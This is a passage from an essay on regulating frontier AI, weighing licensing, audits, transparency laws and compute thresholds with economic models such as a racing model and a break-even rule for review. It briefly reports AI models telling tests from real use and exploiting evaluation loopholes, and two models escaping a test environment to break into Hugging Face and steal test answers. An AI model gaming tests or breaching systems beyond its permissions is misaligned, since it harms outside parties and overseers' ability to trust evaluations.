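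Hayek's argument applies better to a model's benefits than to its dangers. Millions of users discover what a model is good for, and the prices they will pay reflect some of what they learn. Prices leave out harm to people outside the sale, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with a model's help. A few companies, rather than millions of users, have most of the knowledge about dangerous abilities, and some of it nobody has, because even the builders of these systems understand their workings poorly, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. An overseer therefore has to get information about dangers from a handful of firms. Transparency laws and audits do that without requiring anyone to estimate a model's total value to society. A licensing office has to make some such estimate, at least when a model is both useful and risky.

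Ball argues that people learn how to make AI safe largely by using it, and this version of the argument is harder to answer. Anthropic released its Fable model with very restrictive safeguards, and Ball expected that it could have loosened them without losing safety once it had seen how large numbers of people used the model. A regulator that forbids release until a company has proved its safeguards work may stop the company from gathering the proof. Releasing the model to a limited group would produce some of that evidence, but less. For some dangers, above all biological weapons, nobody would want to learn from failures.

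Testing before release has also become less reliable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. This weakens a licence based on a single round of tests, but it also weakens a company's own assurance. Supervision that continues after release is less affected.

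The British scholar David Collingridge argued that while a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know enough to choose a better one. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits depend on the technology, and change is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) compares change at this later stage to putting a genie back in its bottle. Bengio and his co-authors describe a similar "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

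Opponents of licensing tend to stress the danger of acting early. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2023) warned that a bad solution can take decades to undo once somebody profits from it, and gave leaded petrol as his example. But leaded petrol was a product, and by Howard's own account manufacturers developed safer alternatives only after legislators intervened, so the example illustrates the danger of waiting at least as well as the danger of acting early. Howard also wrote, "We have time", citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 per cent, but that is hard to defend given the progress of the three years since.

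The dilemma is a reason to prefer measures that a government can reverse. Repealing a reporting duty is fairly easy. Closing an agency is harder, because it has staff and companies have organised themselves around its approval. Publishing a model's weights is harder still to undo, since people who have downloaded them can keep them.

### Blame for harm, no credit for benefit

Officials can expect hearings and headlines if they approve a model that later causes a disaster, but they seldom meet anyone harmed by the delay of a useful model, because most of those people never learn what they missed. Economists developed this argument about medicines, and others have tried to measure the delays in approving them.

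As a hypothetical example of this incentive, suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and a three-month delay for further work would remove the danger but cost users $200 million. The expected damage is $100 million, less than the cost of delay, so releasing the model now is better for society. But suppose the official feels a tenth of any damage as blame, and only a hundredth of the cost of delay. For the official, releasing the model then carries an expected $10 million of blame and waiting carries $2 million, so the official waits.

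Refusing is even easier when no published standard exists, because nobody can show that the refusal was wrong. Ball predicted in June 2026 that the American government would refuse every request for a general release until it had such a standard. He was too pessimistic in at least one case. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Anthropic redeployed Fable at the end of that month, after working with officials on a system to detect attempts to get around its safeguards. The company, which had plenty of reason to resent the delay, asked for a more standardised way of approving models.

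The argument is probably weaker for AI than for medicines. A patient may never hear of the drug that would have helped, but an AI developer knows what each week of waiting costs and can pay lobbyists to complain. If the official in the example felt a tenth of the harm from delay and a tenth of the harm from release, they would release the model.

Timidity is also difficult to tell from prudence. If the chance of disaster is 3 per cent, the expected damage is $300 million and the delay is justified. Nobody can currently distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 3 per cent risk for a new model, so an official who delays out of timidity may still be making the right decision.

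These incentives affect government licensing offices and government committees with a veto. A commercial auditor has nearly the opposite problem, since the client who pays for the audit wants to pass. Members of a company's own committee are affected by delay when it hurts the company's results. A transparency law doesn't require anyone's approval, so nobody can be blamed for giving it. Setting a deadline for a licensing office and requiring it to publish its reasons for refusal would make excessive caution more visible.

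### Capture and the cost to newcomers

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because the state can keep competitors out, which firms can't do alone. A rule may be worth millions to each established firm and cost each consumer a few dollars, so the firms do most of the lobbying. Howard applied this argument to AI. If development required a licence, a newcomer would need permission before building a model as good as those the established companies already have. The licensing board would decide who could build what may become the world's most powerful technology, and everybody with money at stake would try to influence the board.

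Officials can favour some applicants without being corrupt. The forum post *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* includes a short story in which an agency repeatedly refuses a small laboratory's request for computing power to run a harmless experiment on how models work inside. Large AI companies and defence contractors get approval, because officials know them and designed the forms around the kind of request they make. The post offers its stories as illustrations of patterns, and they show only that such favouritism is possible. Still, the mechanism is believable, because a reviewer with little time will find familiar applicants easier to approve.

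Capture can make a regulator lenient or lead it to keep out competitors. A lenient licensing office leaves the public about as exposed as having no office would, and also gives people false assurance. A regulator that keeps out competitors is worse than none, because the public pays higher prices and gets no safety in return. Only an overseer with the power to exclude companies can keep competitors out. Licensing offices have that power, and so would a self-regulatory organisation with compulsory membership, in which the established firms would also write the rules.

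However, newcomers to the frontier are not small businesses. Howard himself put the cost of training GPT-4 at around $100 million. Compliance costs of $5 million would add 5 per cent, which would hardly deter a company able to raise the rest, but they would take half the budget of a firm with $10 million to spend. The burden on small firms is therefore modest as long as the law covers only frontier models, but serious if its definition expands to cover ordinary ones.

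Expertise inside government would also help prevent capture, as Anderljung and colleagues argued. Howard agreed, and he wanted governments to build their capacity even though he opposed the licence.

### Rules that outlive what they measure

Legislators can rarely forbid danger itself, so they restrict something easier to measure that usually accompanies it, which lawyers call a proxy. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a proxy for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more consistently than an instruction to drive safely. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, collects cases in which new technology caused a proxy to stop serving the law's purpose.

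An earlier American export control closely resembles today's rules for AI. In 1991 it covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second, because hostile governments could use such machines to design missiles and nuclear weapons. Foreign manufacturers were soon selling faster computers, so the Clinton administration raised the limit to 1,500 million in 1994, to 7,000 million in 1996 and, after three increases in 2000 alone, to 85,000 million, more than 400 times the original figure. Meanwhile, buyers had learned to link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers. Limits on single machines could no longer work, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

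Laws on frontier AI mostly use a training-compute threshold as a proxy for a model's ability. President Biden's 2023 order required reports above 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act applies extra scrutiny from 10^25, as Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* notes. Epoch AI's estimates show how loose the relation between compute and ability had become by 2026.

| Model | Release | Estimated training operations | Epoch index score | Thresholds exceeded |
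|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 | both |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 | 10^25 only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 | neither |

DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5 eight months later with about a seventh of the computation, and matched or beat Grok 4 with about a fiftieth. Epoch AI labels the computation figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, and the scores are too close to rank the three models with confidence, but a fiftyfold gap is wide enough to allow for large errors in the estimates. The index measures general ability rather than danger. Even so, a law that relied only on a threshold of 10^26 operations would have covered Grok 4, the oldest of the three, and missed the other two, which were about as capable.

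The threshold can also become too broad. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to cross it, including companies far behind the frontier. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* adds that many common harms, such as bias and disinformation, come from models well below these thresholds, and that developers might move their training to countries with looser rules.

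An outdated rule can fail at its purpose and also do harm by taking scarce safety staff away from useful work. In another story from the forum post, a safety researcher suspects that a new model has dangerous abilities, but her manager orders her to work on a minor flaw in face recognition because the agency's old standard tests for it.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) defends a more modest use of thresholds: deciding which models deserve a closer look, with a procedure for updating the threshold. A company whose harmless model crosses the threshold then faces an evaluation, rather than the ban that a stricter law might impose. This limits the burden of false alarms, but it doesn't help catch dangerous models that stay below the threshold.

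Officials can update rules quickly when they want to. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia redesigned two of its chips to fall just outside the rule. On 17 October 2023 the department announced a new rule that covered them, waived the usual 30-day wait, and put it into force within a week. The department took about a year to announce the new rule, which is far better than four years, but the leading AI model changes about seven times in a year by the index figures above.

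*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends using technical proxies sparingly and regulating AI by its uses and effects. That works for a hiring tool but helps less with a model that thieves could steal before anyone uses it. Ball would instead regulate the company as a whole. He expects that developers may eventually update a model's weights every day, or keep different weights for every user, which would leave no single "model" for an office to approve.

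This objection applies to more kinds of oversight than most do, because transparency and audit laws also have to define whom they cover. A mistake does less harm under a law like California's SB 53, since a wrongly included company has to write a report but doesn't have to wait for permission. An internal company committee needs no threshold, because it can review whatever the company builds.

### Restraint that binds only the compliant

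In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) accepts that governments can regulate how people use AI at home, but he gives three reasons to doubt that they can restrain the development of more capable systems.

The first difficulty is verification. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons programmes because enrichment plants are large, tests shake the ground, and bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, whose supply chains governments can watch. Biological weapons are harder to detect, though suppliers of synthetic DNA can check orders against lists of dangerous sequences. Koonin considers AI the hardest of the three to verify. A data centre that trains a language model looks like one that forecasts the weather, and anyone who has the finished weights can copy them in seconds.

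He also thinks the history of climate treaties shows that self-interested governments keep only those agreements that require little sacrifice. The temptation to cheat on an AI agreement would be greater, because AI brings military as well as economic advantages. Democracies would comply openly, while authoritarian states could do as they liked in secret.

Koonin's remaining limit is that AI is useful in so many fields. Most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, but giving up more capable AI would mean forgoing better diagnoses, harvests and weather forecasts. He expects doctors, farmers and software developers to resist until any government gives way. He concludes that restraint would bind law-abiding developers and leave the most worrying ones free, possibly with a lead.

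His argument is strong against a worldwide halt to AI development but weaker against a short review of American models, because the frontier is for now much less crowded than the dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions he describes. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. A 30-day review before release would use up about a seventh of the average lead, or a quarter of the smallest. The delays would not add up from one model to the next if the company continued its research during each review. If a development licence stopped training for a month each time, the delays would add up, and seven of them would use up the average lead.

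A licence still could not stop an ability from spreading for long. Open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. At best, a licence gives defenders time to repair software or laboratories time to tighten their screening of DNA orders. Koonin wants heavy spending on such defences, which take time to build.

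How much it matters that other countries escape the rule depends on the danger. An American licence does little to prevent an attack by a foreign government with its own model, but it does apply to a leading American company that might lose control of its system or let thieves copy it. Koonin also suggests that a company could escape supervision by moving abroad or publishing its weights. That is possible, but a company that moved might still be subject to rules on selling to American customers, and one that published its weights would lose much of its income.

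He himself recommends a good deal of oversight. He would require frontier developers in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' abilities, safety tests and incidents, and to let a government body inspect them under confidentiality rules. He also sees merit in copying bank examiners, who stay in constant contact with a company and can demand changes before a problem becomes a crisis. In a footnote he warns that such requirements can turn into "ineffective bureaucratic labyrinths", which makes his support for them more persuasive.

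### Licensing and the concentration of power

Howard's essay, a critique of *Frontier AI Regulation*, argues mainly that licensing could cause a catastrophe of its own. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, will never be used for harm. A regulator that demands such a guarantee will therefore end up letting the public use the model only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the companies will still have the full model and can adapt it, study it and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing fear, a few firms will hold more power than any state, and everyone who craves power will try to join them, bribe them or rob them.

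Howard wrote that if he is wrong about how powerful AI will become and progress stalls, licensing is merely unnecessary and society can live with some regulatory capture. By his argument, the rules do the most harm if AI becomes very powerful, which is the case they were written for.

Ball shares part of this worry. He argued in 2026 that bad outcomes are more likely when only a narrow group has access to frontier AI, because that group will probably be people who are already powerful, including the federal government. At the time, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The restriction was meant to prevent misuse, but it also gave those companies a temporary advantage over everyone else.

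Howard's argument is weak in how it compares a world with licences to one without them. Companies already keep their best models closed because it is profitable, and Howard himself lists data, custom chips and vertical integration as forces that favour the largest companies. His argument therefore depends on how much a licence would add. Open models are about four months behind, so outsiders currently get the full version of a comparable model fairly soon. A licence that applied only to the newest models would leave that pattern mostly intact. A permanent ban on publishing the weights of models above a certain ability would end it and create the lasting divide that Howard feared. The forum post ends with the same scenario, in which open models have disappeared and a few companies run the economy.

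Howard's claim that developing a model cannot be harmful is also doubtful. He reasoned that a model does nothing until someone uses it, but a model can be stolen or used internally before release. Those risks are the main reasons for extending a licence to development.

The argument is compatible with telling the public more. Howard recommended that developers disclose how they build and train their models, and that safety checks and audits take place before anyone connects AI to certain kinds of sensitive infrastructure. Auditing the companies themselves might even reduce the imbalance he described, because outsiders would learn some of what insiders know.

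Howard and Koonin both reject licensing the development of models, but a government could not easily follow both. Koonin wants the United States to stay ahead of countries with different values. Howard wants powerful models to be open to everyone, which would let people in those countries download them too.

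## Theory: why companies may need someone who can stop them

Howard and Koonin distrusted the officials who would hold the power to stop a model. Supporters of oversight worry more about the developers' own managers, who mostly hold that power now. They argue that managers will sometimes go ahead when waiting would be better for everyone else. These arguments can show which way a company's decisions are likely to err, but not that a committee would decide better or that a less burdensome remedy would be inadequate.

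### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a harm that a business causes to people who have no part in its dealings. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an internal test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its testing. This was an externality because OpenAI decided how to run the test and Hugging Face had to deal with the consequences.

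Suppose a developer worth $100 billion can earn $3 billion by releasing a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, and it releases the model.

Developers also ignore benefits that go to other people. If users gain $8 billion more than they pay, the release is worth $11 billion in all and society should want it. So the argument doesn't prove that companies always release too early. It is strongest where the worst outcome would do far more damage than the developer could pay for.

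The best objection is that governments could make companies pay for the harm they cause, through lawsuits (as Senator Hawley suggested) or a tax, and leave the decision to them. But bankruptcy limits what a lawsuit can recover. Another problem, according to Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, is that developers disagree about how risky their work is, and a regulator can't observe what they believe. A developer who is sure that nothing will go wrong won't be deterred by a penalty that applies only if something does. They propose that a regulator first decide whether an algorithm can go straight to the public or needs a trial in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited access. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. In their model this gives the best outcome for society, but it requires an overseer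 who can say no and interpret the results.

### A race in which everyone cuts corners

A company that would suffer badly from a disaster may still risk one if it fears losing to a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team. Each team also feels some enmity, e, towards the others. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than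 a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises that chance by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But its AI is also riskier in the races it would have won anyway, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(e × n), or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. If µ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, and five teams choose 1/5.

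The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In this table, more rivals mean more danger, except when capability counts for much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own strength. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals.

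The risk also rises when teams know each other's capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. The leading team then takes few precautions if a rival is close behind and more if its lead is large. This finding does little to undermine the case for transparency laws, because companies already advertise their models' abilities through test scores, and a law like SB 53 mainly adds information about safety.

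The model has no regulator, but adding one shows why the teams might want someone who can stop them. If an inspector held the two teams with a 50 per cent chance of disaster to a safety level of 0.9, the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent. Each team would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.45. If one team moved to 0.9 alone, it would win only 18 per cent of races and its payoff would fall to about 0.16.

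The model's main weakness is that it assumes a single race that ends with one winner, whereas the lead in real AI development has changed hands about every seven weeks. A company that loses the lead for a month can win it back, so a rival's success is less of a catastrophe, which in the model means lower enmity. Halving the enmity between two ignorant teams cuts the risk from 50 per cent to zero. Because its results are this sensitive, the model can show what makes a race more dangerous but not how dangerous the present one is. An inspector would also have to cover all the serious competitors, and an American inspector would not cover those in China.

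### "Pacing the Frontier"

One company could still pull away from the rest if it were the first to have AI systems take over AI research. Employees of the frontier companies raised the possibility of automated AI research in "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that progress might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

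By the end of the first day, 1,134 people had signed the statement, 267 of them anonymously, according to a saved copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week later, Congressman Gottheimer put the number above 1,300 (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*). He went further than the signatories and called for mandatory rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Dean Ball, who by then worked for OpenAI.

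The signatories know the technology and mostly profit when it advances quickly, so their worry deserves more weight than the same worry from an outsider. They were also a small minority of staff. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count that puts them at 9.8 per cent of employees at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. The companies gave up little by endorsing the statement, because it bound nobody. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

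Some of the signatories shared the fear of bureaucracy. One OpenAI employee signed while promising to resist "a bureaucratic hell of endless unachievable gates". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, criticised the statement for a different reason, asking how stronger oversight would solve the problem at all. Delaying a dangerous model helps only if somebody uses the time to make it safe.

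By September the companies' leaders were blunter. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to agree on a pacing framework among themselves. Companies can start work on a framework without waiting for Congress, but any of them can leave when the agreement becomes expensive.

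### Who can say no

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) responds to those September warnings. It defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while that can still change the outcome, and to answer for it if they don't. It calls on every developer, investor, regulator and user of frontier AI to answer three questions in public: who inside the organisation can say no; who outside it checks the decision, and what they can do if they disagree; and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check.

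Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly distinguish between an evaluator and a supervisor. An evaluator inside a company can look, warn and perhaps publish. A bank supervisor does not rely on the bank's goodwill to get paid, and can go from asking questions to issuing warnings, then orders, and finally forbid something. As far as they could see, no AI company had described an outsider who could stop anything. They test a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

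They are wary of committees because a group can spread responsibility until nobody has any. They say the owner of a decision should be "Not a committee, function, or title, but a person". An oversight committee could meet this requirement if one named member had to sign each decision and anyone could object without harm to their career.

The OpenAI incident supports Rosenbacke and colleagues' concern about time. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July. A committee that met every three months might have learned of the problem only after it was over. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want each developer to publish how long a model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, and to publish a rule for what the checkers must finish before the next step.

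For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only that companies publish their answers, figures and rule, which a company can do alone without giving away technical secrets. Later, a contract would give an outsider the power to stop a release. A law would follow, because a company facing an expensive stop could withdraw from a contract. The weakness of this plan is that the outsider might not use the power. Swiss supervisors had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had been concerned about it for years, but they never used their strongest power before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues give this example themselves, and they concede that the theories they draw on do not establish that their measures will work. Three of them disclose that they develop tools for this sort of decision review.

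### Buyers can't tell who is careful

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how hidden faults can ruin a market. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer an average price, and owners of good cars stop selling. Something similar could happen in AI. If a developer spends an extra $200 million on safety testing and customers can't see the difference, it can't charge them more, and a rival that skips the extra testing can spend that $200 million on computing.

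Rosenbacke and colleagues think disclosure could help careful developers sell more. A hospital or bank has to defend its decisions to patients or regulators, so it should prefer a developer that can show who checked a system and who could have stopped it. They admit that this works only if buyers, insurers and investors ask these questions and act on the answers.

Markets can reveal quality without a government office. Large customers can run their own tests, and private certifiers can sell a seal of approval. That should work for faults a customer would notice, such as wrong diagnoses. It works less well for a rare disaster, which leaves no track record to study and may hurt people who never bought the product. A bank choosing an AI model to read contracts has little reason to pay extra for one that is less able to help terrorists.

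Hidden information is therefore a good reason for audits with published results, but it does not by itself justify a licence. If buyers would act on the truth, someone only has to tell them. The case for a licence also depends on buyers being willing to buy even if they knew about a danger, because the harm would fall on someone else.

### What waiting is worth

Caution is more valuable when a mistake can't be undone. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, asked how quickly a society should adopt a technology that might be harmful. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely. If a disaster happens, the sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some of them can't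 switch back.

A sector should adopt the new technology once its present gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the chance of the disaster striking soon, times the chance of being unable to switch back, times the value of the lost output and the damage that would follow. In the paper's example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that one is coming falls to about 13 per cent, and after forty years it is about 3 per cent.

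With these numbers, the best plan takes about 40 years to reach full adoption if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress makes slower adoption better because a more capable technology does more damage and a short delay loses little of a very large future gain.

The 40 years depend on the example's assumptions and shouldn't be read as advice about AI. The new technology in the example starts out no better than the old one and is only about 6 per cent better after a decade at the lower growth rate, so waiting gives up almost no benefit at first. The result also requires the damage to exceed the technology's benefits. Where damage is small, faster growth should speed up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman add that faster adoption may be best if rules can prevent misuse. Even for large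 dangers, they don't recommend the same delay for every sector. One of their remedies lets low-risk sectors choose freely whether to adopt the technology and holds back high-risk ones until a set date.

They also assume that people learn about the danger simply as time passes. Ball argued that people learn mainly by using AI, and if he is right, they learn less by waiting. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They prove that a cap on how fast a company may scale up a technology, adjusted as the regulator learns more, gives the best worst-case guarantee. The company can always go slower than the cap, so the regulator does not have to know everything the company knows. That partly answers Hayek's objection about scattered knowledge. But they assume that the regulator wants what society wants, so the guarantee would not hold if the industry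 had captured the regulator.

Slowing down can also add danger. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) separates the risk that comes with each gain in ability from the risk that builds up each month while a model of a given ability is in use. Slower research leaves the first risk unchanged and lengthens exposure to the second, though it also gives safety research more time. Another option in Gan's model is to move computing power from customers to safety research without changing the pace of development. This cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent in one scenario, and from 25 to 14 per cent in a milder one. The starting percentages are assumptions, but the comparison suggests that an overseer could sometimes ask for more safety work instead of a delay.

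### A break-even rule

A single inequality can bring most of these considerations together. Review pays when

**probability of a serious defect × chance that the review catches it × damage > cost of delay + cost of the review.**

The probability should count only defects that the company's own tests have missed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this probability is 2 per cent, a defect would cause $20 billion in damage, the delay costs $150 million and the review costs $10 million. Review is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than $160 million of expected harm.

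| Chance of catching a defect | Expected harm prevented | Result after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $40 million | loses $120 million |
| 30% | $120 million | loses $40 million |
| 40% | $160 million | breaks even |
| 50% | $200 million | gains $40 million |
| 80% | $320 million | gains $160 million |

With its powers and the delay it causes held constant, an office that does more harm than good when it catches 30 per cent of defects becomes a net benefit when it catches 50 per cent. A reviewer who knows too little can therefore leave the public worse off than having no reviewer, because catching a few more defects doesn't make up for the delay. This makes it more troubling that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, as Bengio and his co-authors warned.

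False alarms raise the catch rate needed to break even. If the reviewers wrongly hold up one sound model in ten, at a cost of $200 million each time, that rate rises from 40 to about 45 per cent. Larger damage lowers it sharply. If a defect would cause $200 billion in damage and there are no false alarms, a review breaks even by catching only 4 per cent of defects. So two people who agree about how slow and how competent an agency would be can still disagree about whether to create it, because they disagree about how bad the worst case is.

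The rule can also compare a committee that can stop a release with an audit that runs alongside the company's work and delays nothing. Suppose both catch half of the defects, but the company fixes only half of those the auditor reports. The audit prevents $100 million of expected harm at a cost of $10 million, for a net benefit of $90 million. The committee prevents $200 million at a cost of $160 million, for a net benefit of $40 million. If the committee did most of its work during the company's own testing and its delay cost only $30 million, its net benefit would rise to $160 million, more than the audit's. The case for a power to stop releases therefore depends heavily on how often companies ignore warnings and how much of the review can take place before launch. Even a power that officials rarely use can be worth its cost if the threat of it makes companies fix what auditors find.

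### Amodei's change of mind, and who gains

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has moved from one side of this calculation towards the other. He writes in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in 2023 and 2024 he took seriously both Hayek's point about officials' ignorance and Collingridge's dilemma. He expected grave dangers but couldn't tell what form they would take or how to test for them. A law written then might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including SB 53, which would produce evidence for more precise rules later. In January 2026 he still wanted governments to "Intervene as surgically as possible", a principle thezvi quotes in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

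Amodei says new evidence changed his mind. In April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June he concluded that the risks were "clearly here". He now wants compulsory testing by outsiders, modelled on aircraft certification, and wants the government to have the power to block models that fail.

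Amodei raised his estimates of two quantities in the break-even rule, the probability of a defect and the damage it would do. The essay gives much less reason to raise the estimate of how many defects a reviewer would catch. As evidence against fixed rules, a footnote by Amodei says that in Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, requirements that matter little can take 95 per cent of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He tries to reduce the problem by limiting the blocking power to four kinds of catastrophic risk.

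He also accepts the complaint that agencies are slow when they regulate what AI produces. In the essay, he asks drug regulators to speed up, because a typical medicine spends seven or eight years in their system and AI may soon produce many more candidates. He can hold this view and still support an AI agency if a flawed AI model can do far more damage than a flawed medicine, but he would have to keep that agency from becoming as slow.

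Critics suspect that companies ask for such rules because they would gain from them. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) applies that suspicion to calls for a slower pace, on the grounds that a race that costs billions may not be the best way to sell AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the fixed costs of oversight favour the largest developers, but they cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in eleven months. A company with commitments that large needs revenue soon, so long delays would hurt it.

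The racing model suggests that the charge could be true without settling the matter, because both teams in the example gained when an inspector held them to a higher standard, and so did everyone a disaster would have hurt. It is more useful to ask whether a rule makes the leading companies safer or keeps new ones out. Amodei's proposal would cover only models above a threshold of computing power, which for now spares small developers. It would favour the leading companies much more if their own staff wrote the tests that every later entrant had to pass.

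## Statistical studies: what approval and compliance rules have cost and prevented

Applying the break-even rule requires real figures, and economists have measured delays and products kept off the market in several regulated industries. They usually compare the years before and after a new law, two places with different laws, or companies just above and below a legal threshold. Governments did not assign these laws at random, so other changes may explain part of each result. The studies give rough estimates of what approval rules delayed or prevented in those industries, and one also measures the benefits.

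### What the 1962 drug law cost

Before 1962, the FDA had 180 days to block a new drug if its maker had not shown that it was safe. In 1962, Congress removed the time limit, required makers to prove that a drug worked, and let the FDA regulate how they tested it. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that patients lost much more than they gained from these changes.

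Peltzman counted drugs that contained a compound nobody had sold before. Companies introduced 41.5 of them a year on average from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the law, he fitted a statistical model to data from 1948 to 1962, using prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, 25 more than companies introduced. He compared the value of the missing drugs with the money patients no longer wasted on useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

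A comparison with Britain supports him. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960 and 1961, but about half as many from 1966 to 1971. If a worldwide shortage of discoveries had caused the American decline, Britain's introductions should have fallen just as far.

The size of the effect is less certain. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed, and Peltzman's model, fitted to only fifteen yearly observations, predicted that it would recover. If it would instead have stayed at 27 without the law, then the law prevented about 11 new drugs a year rather than 25. Congress also changed the deadline, the standard of proof and the testing rules together, so the study can't show which of these changes reduced the number of new drugs.

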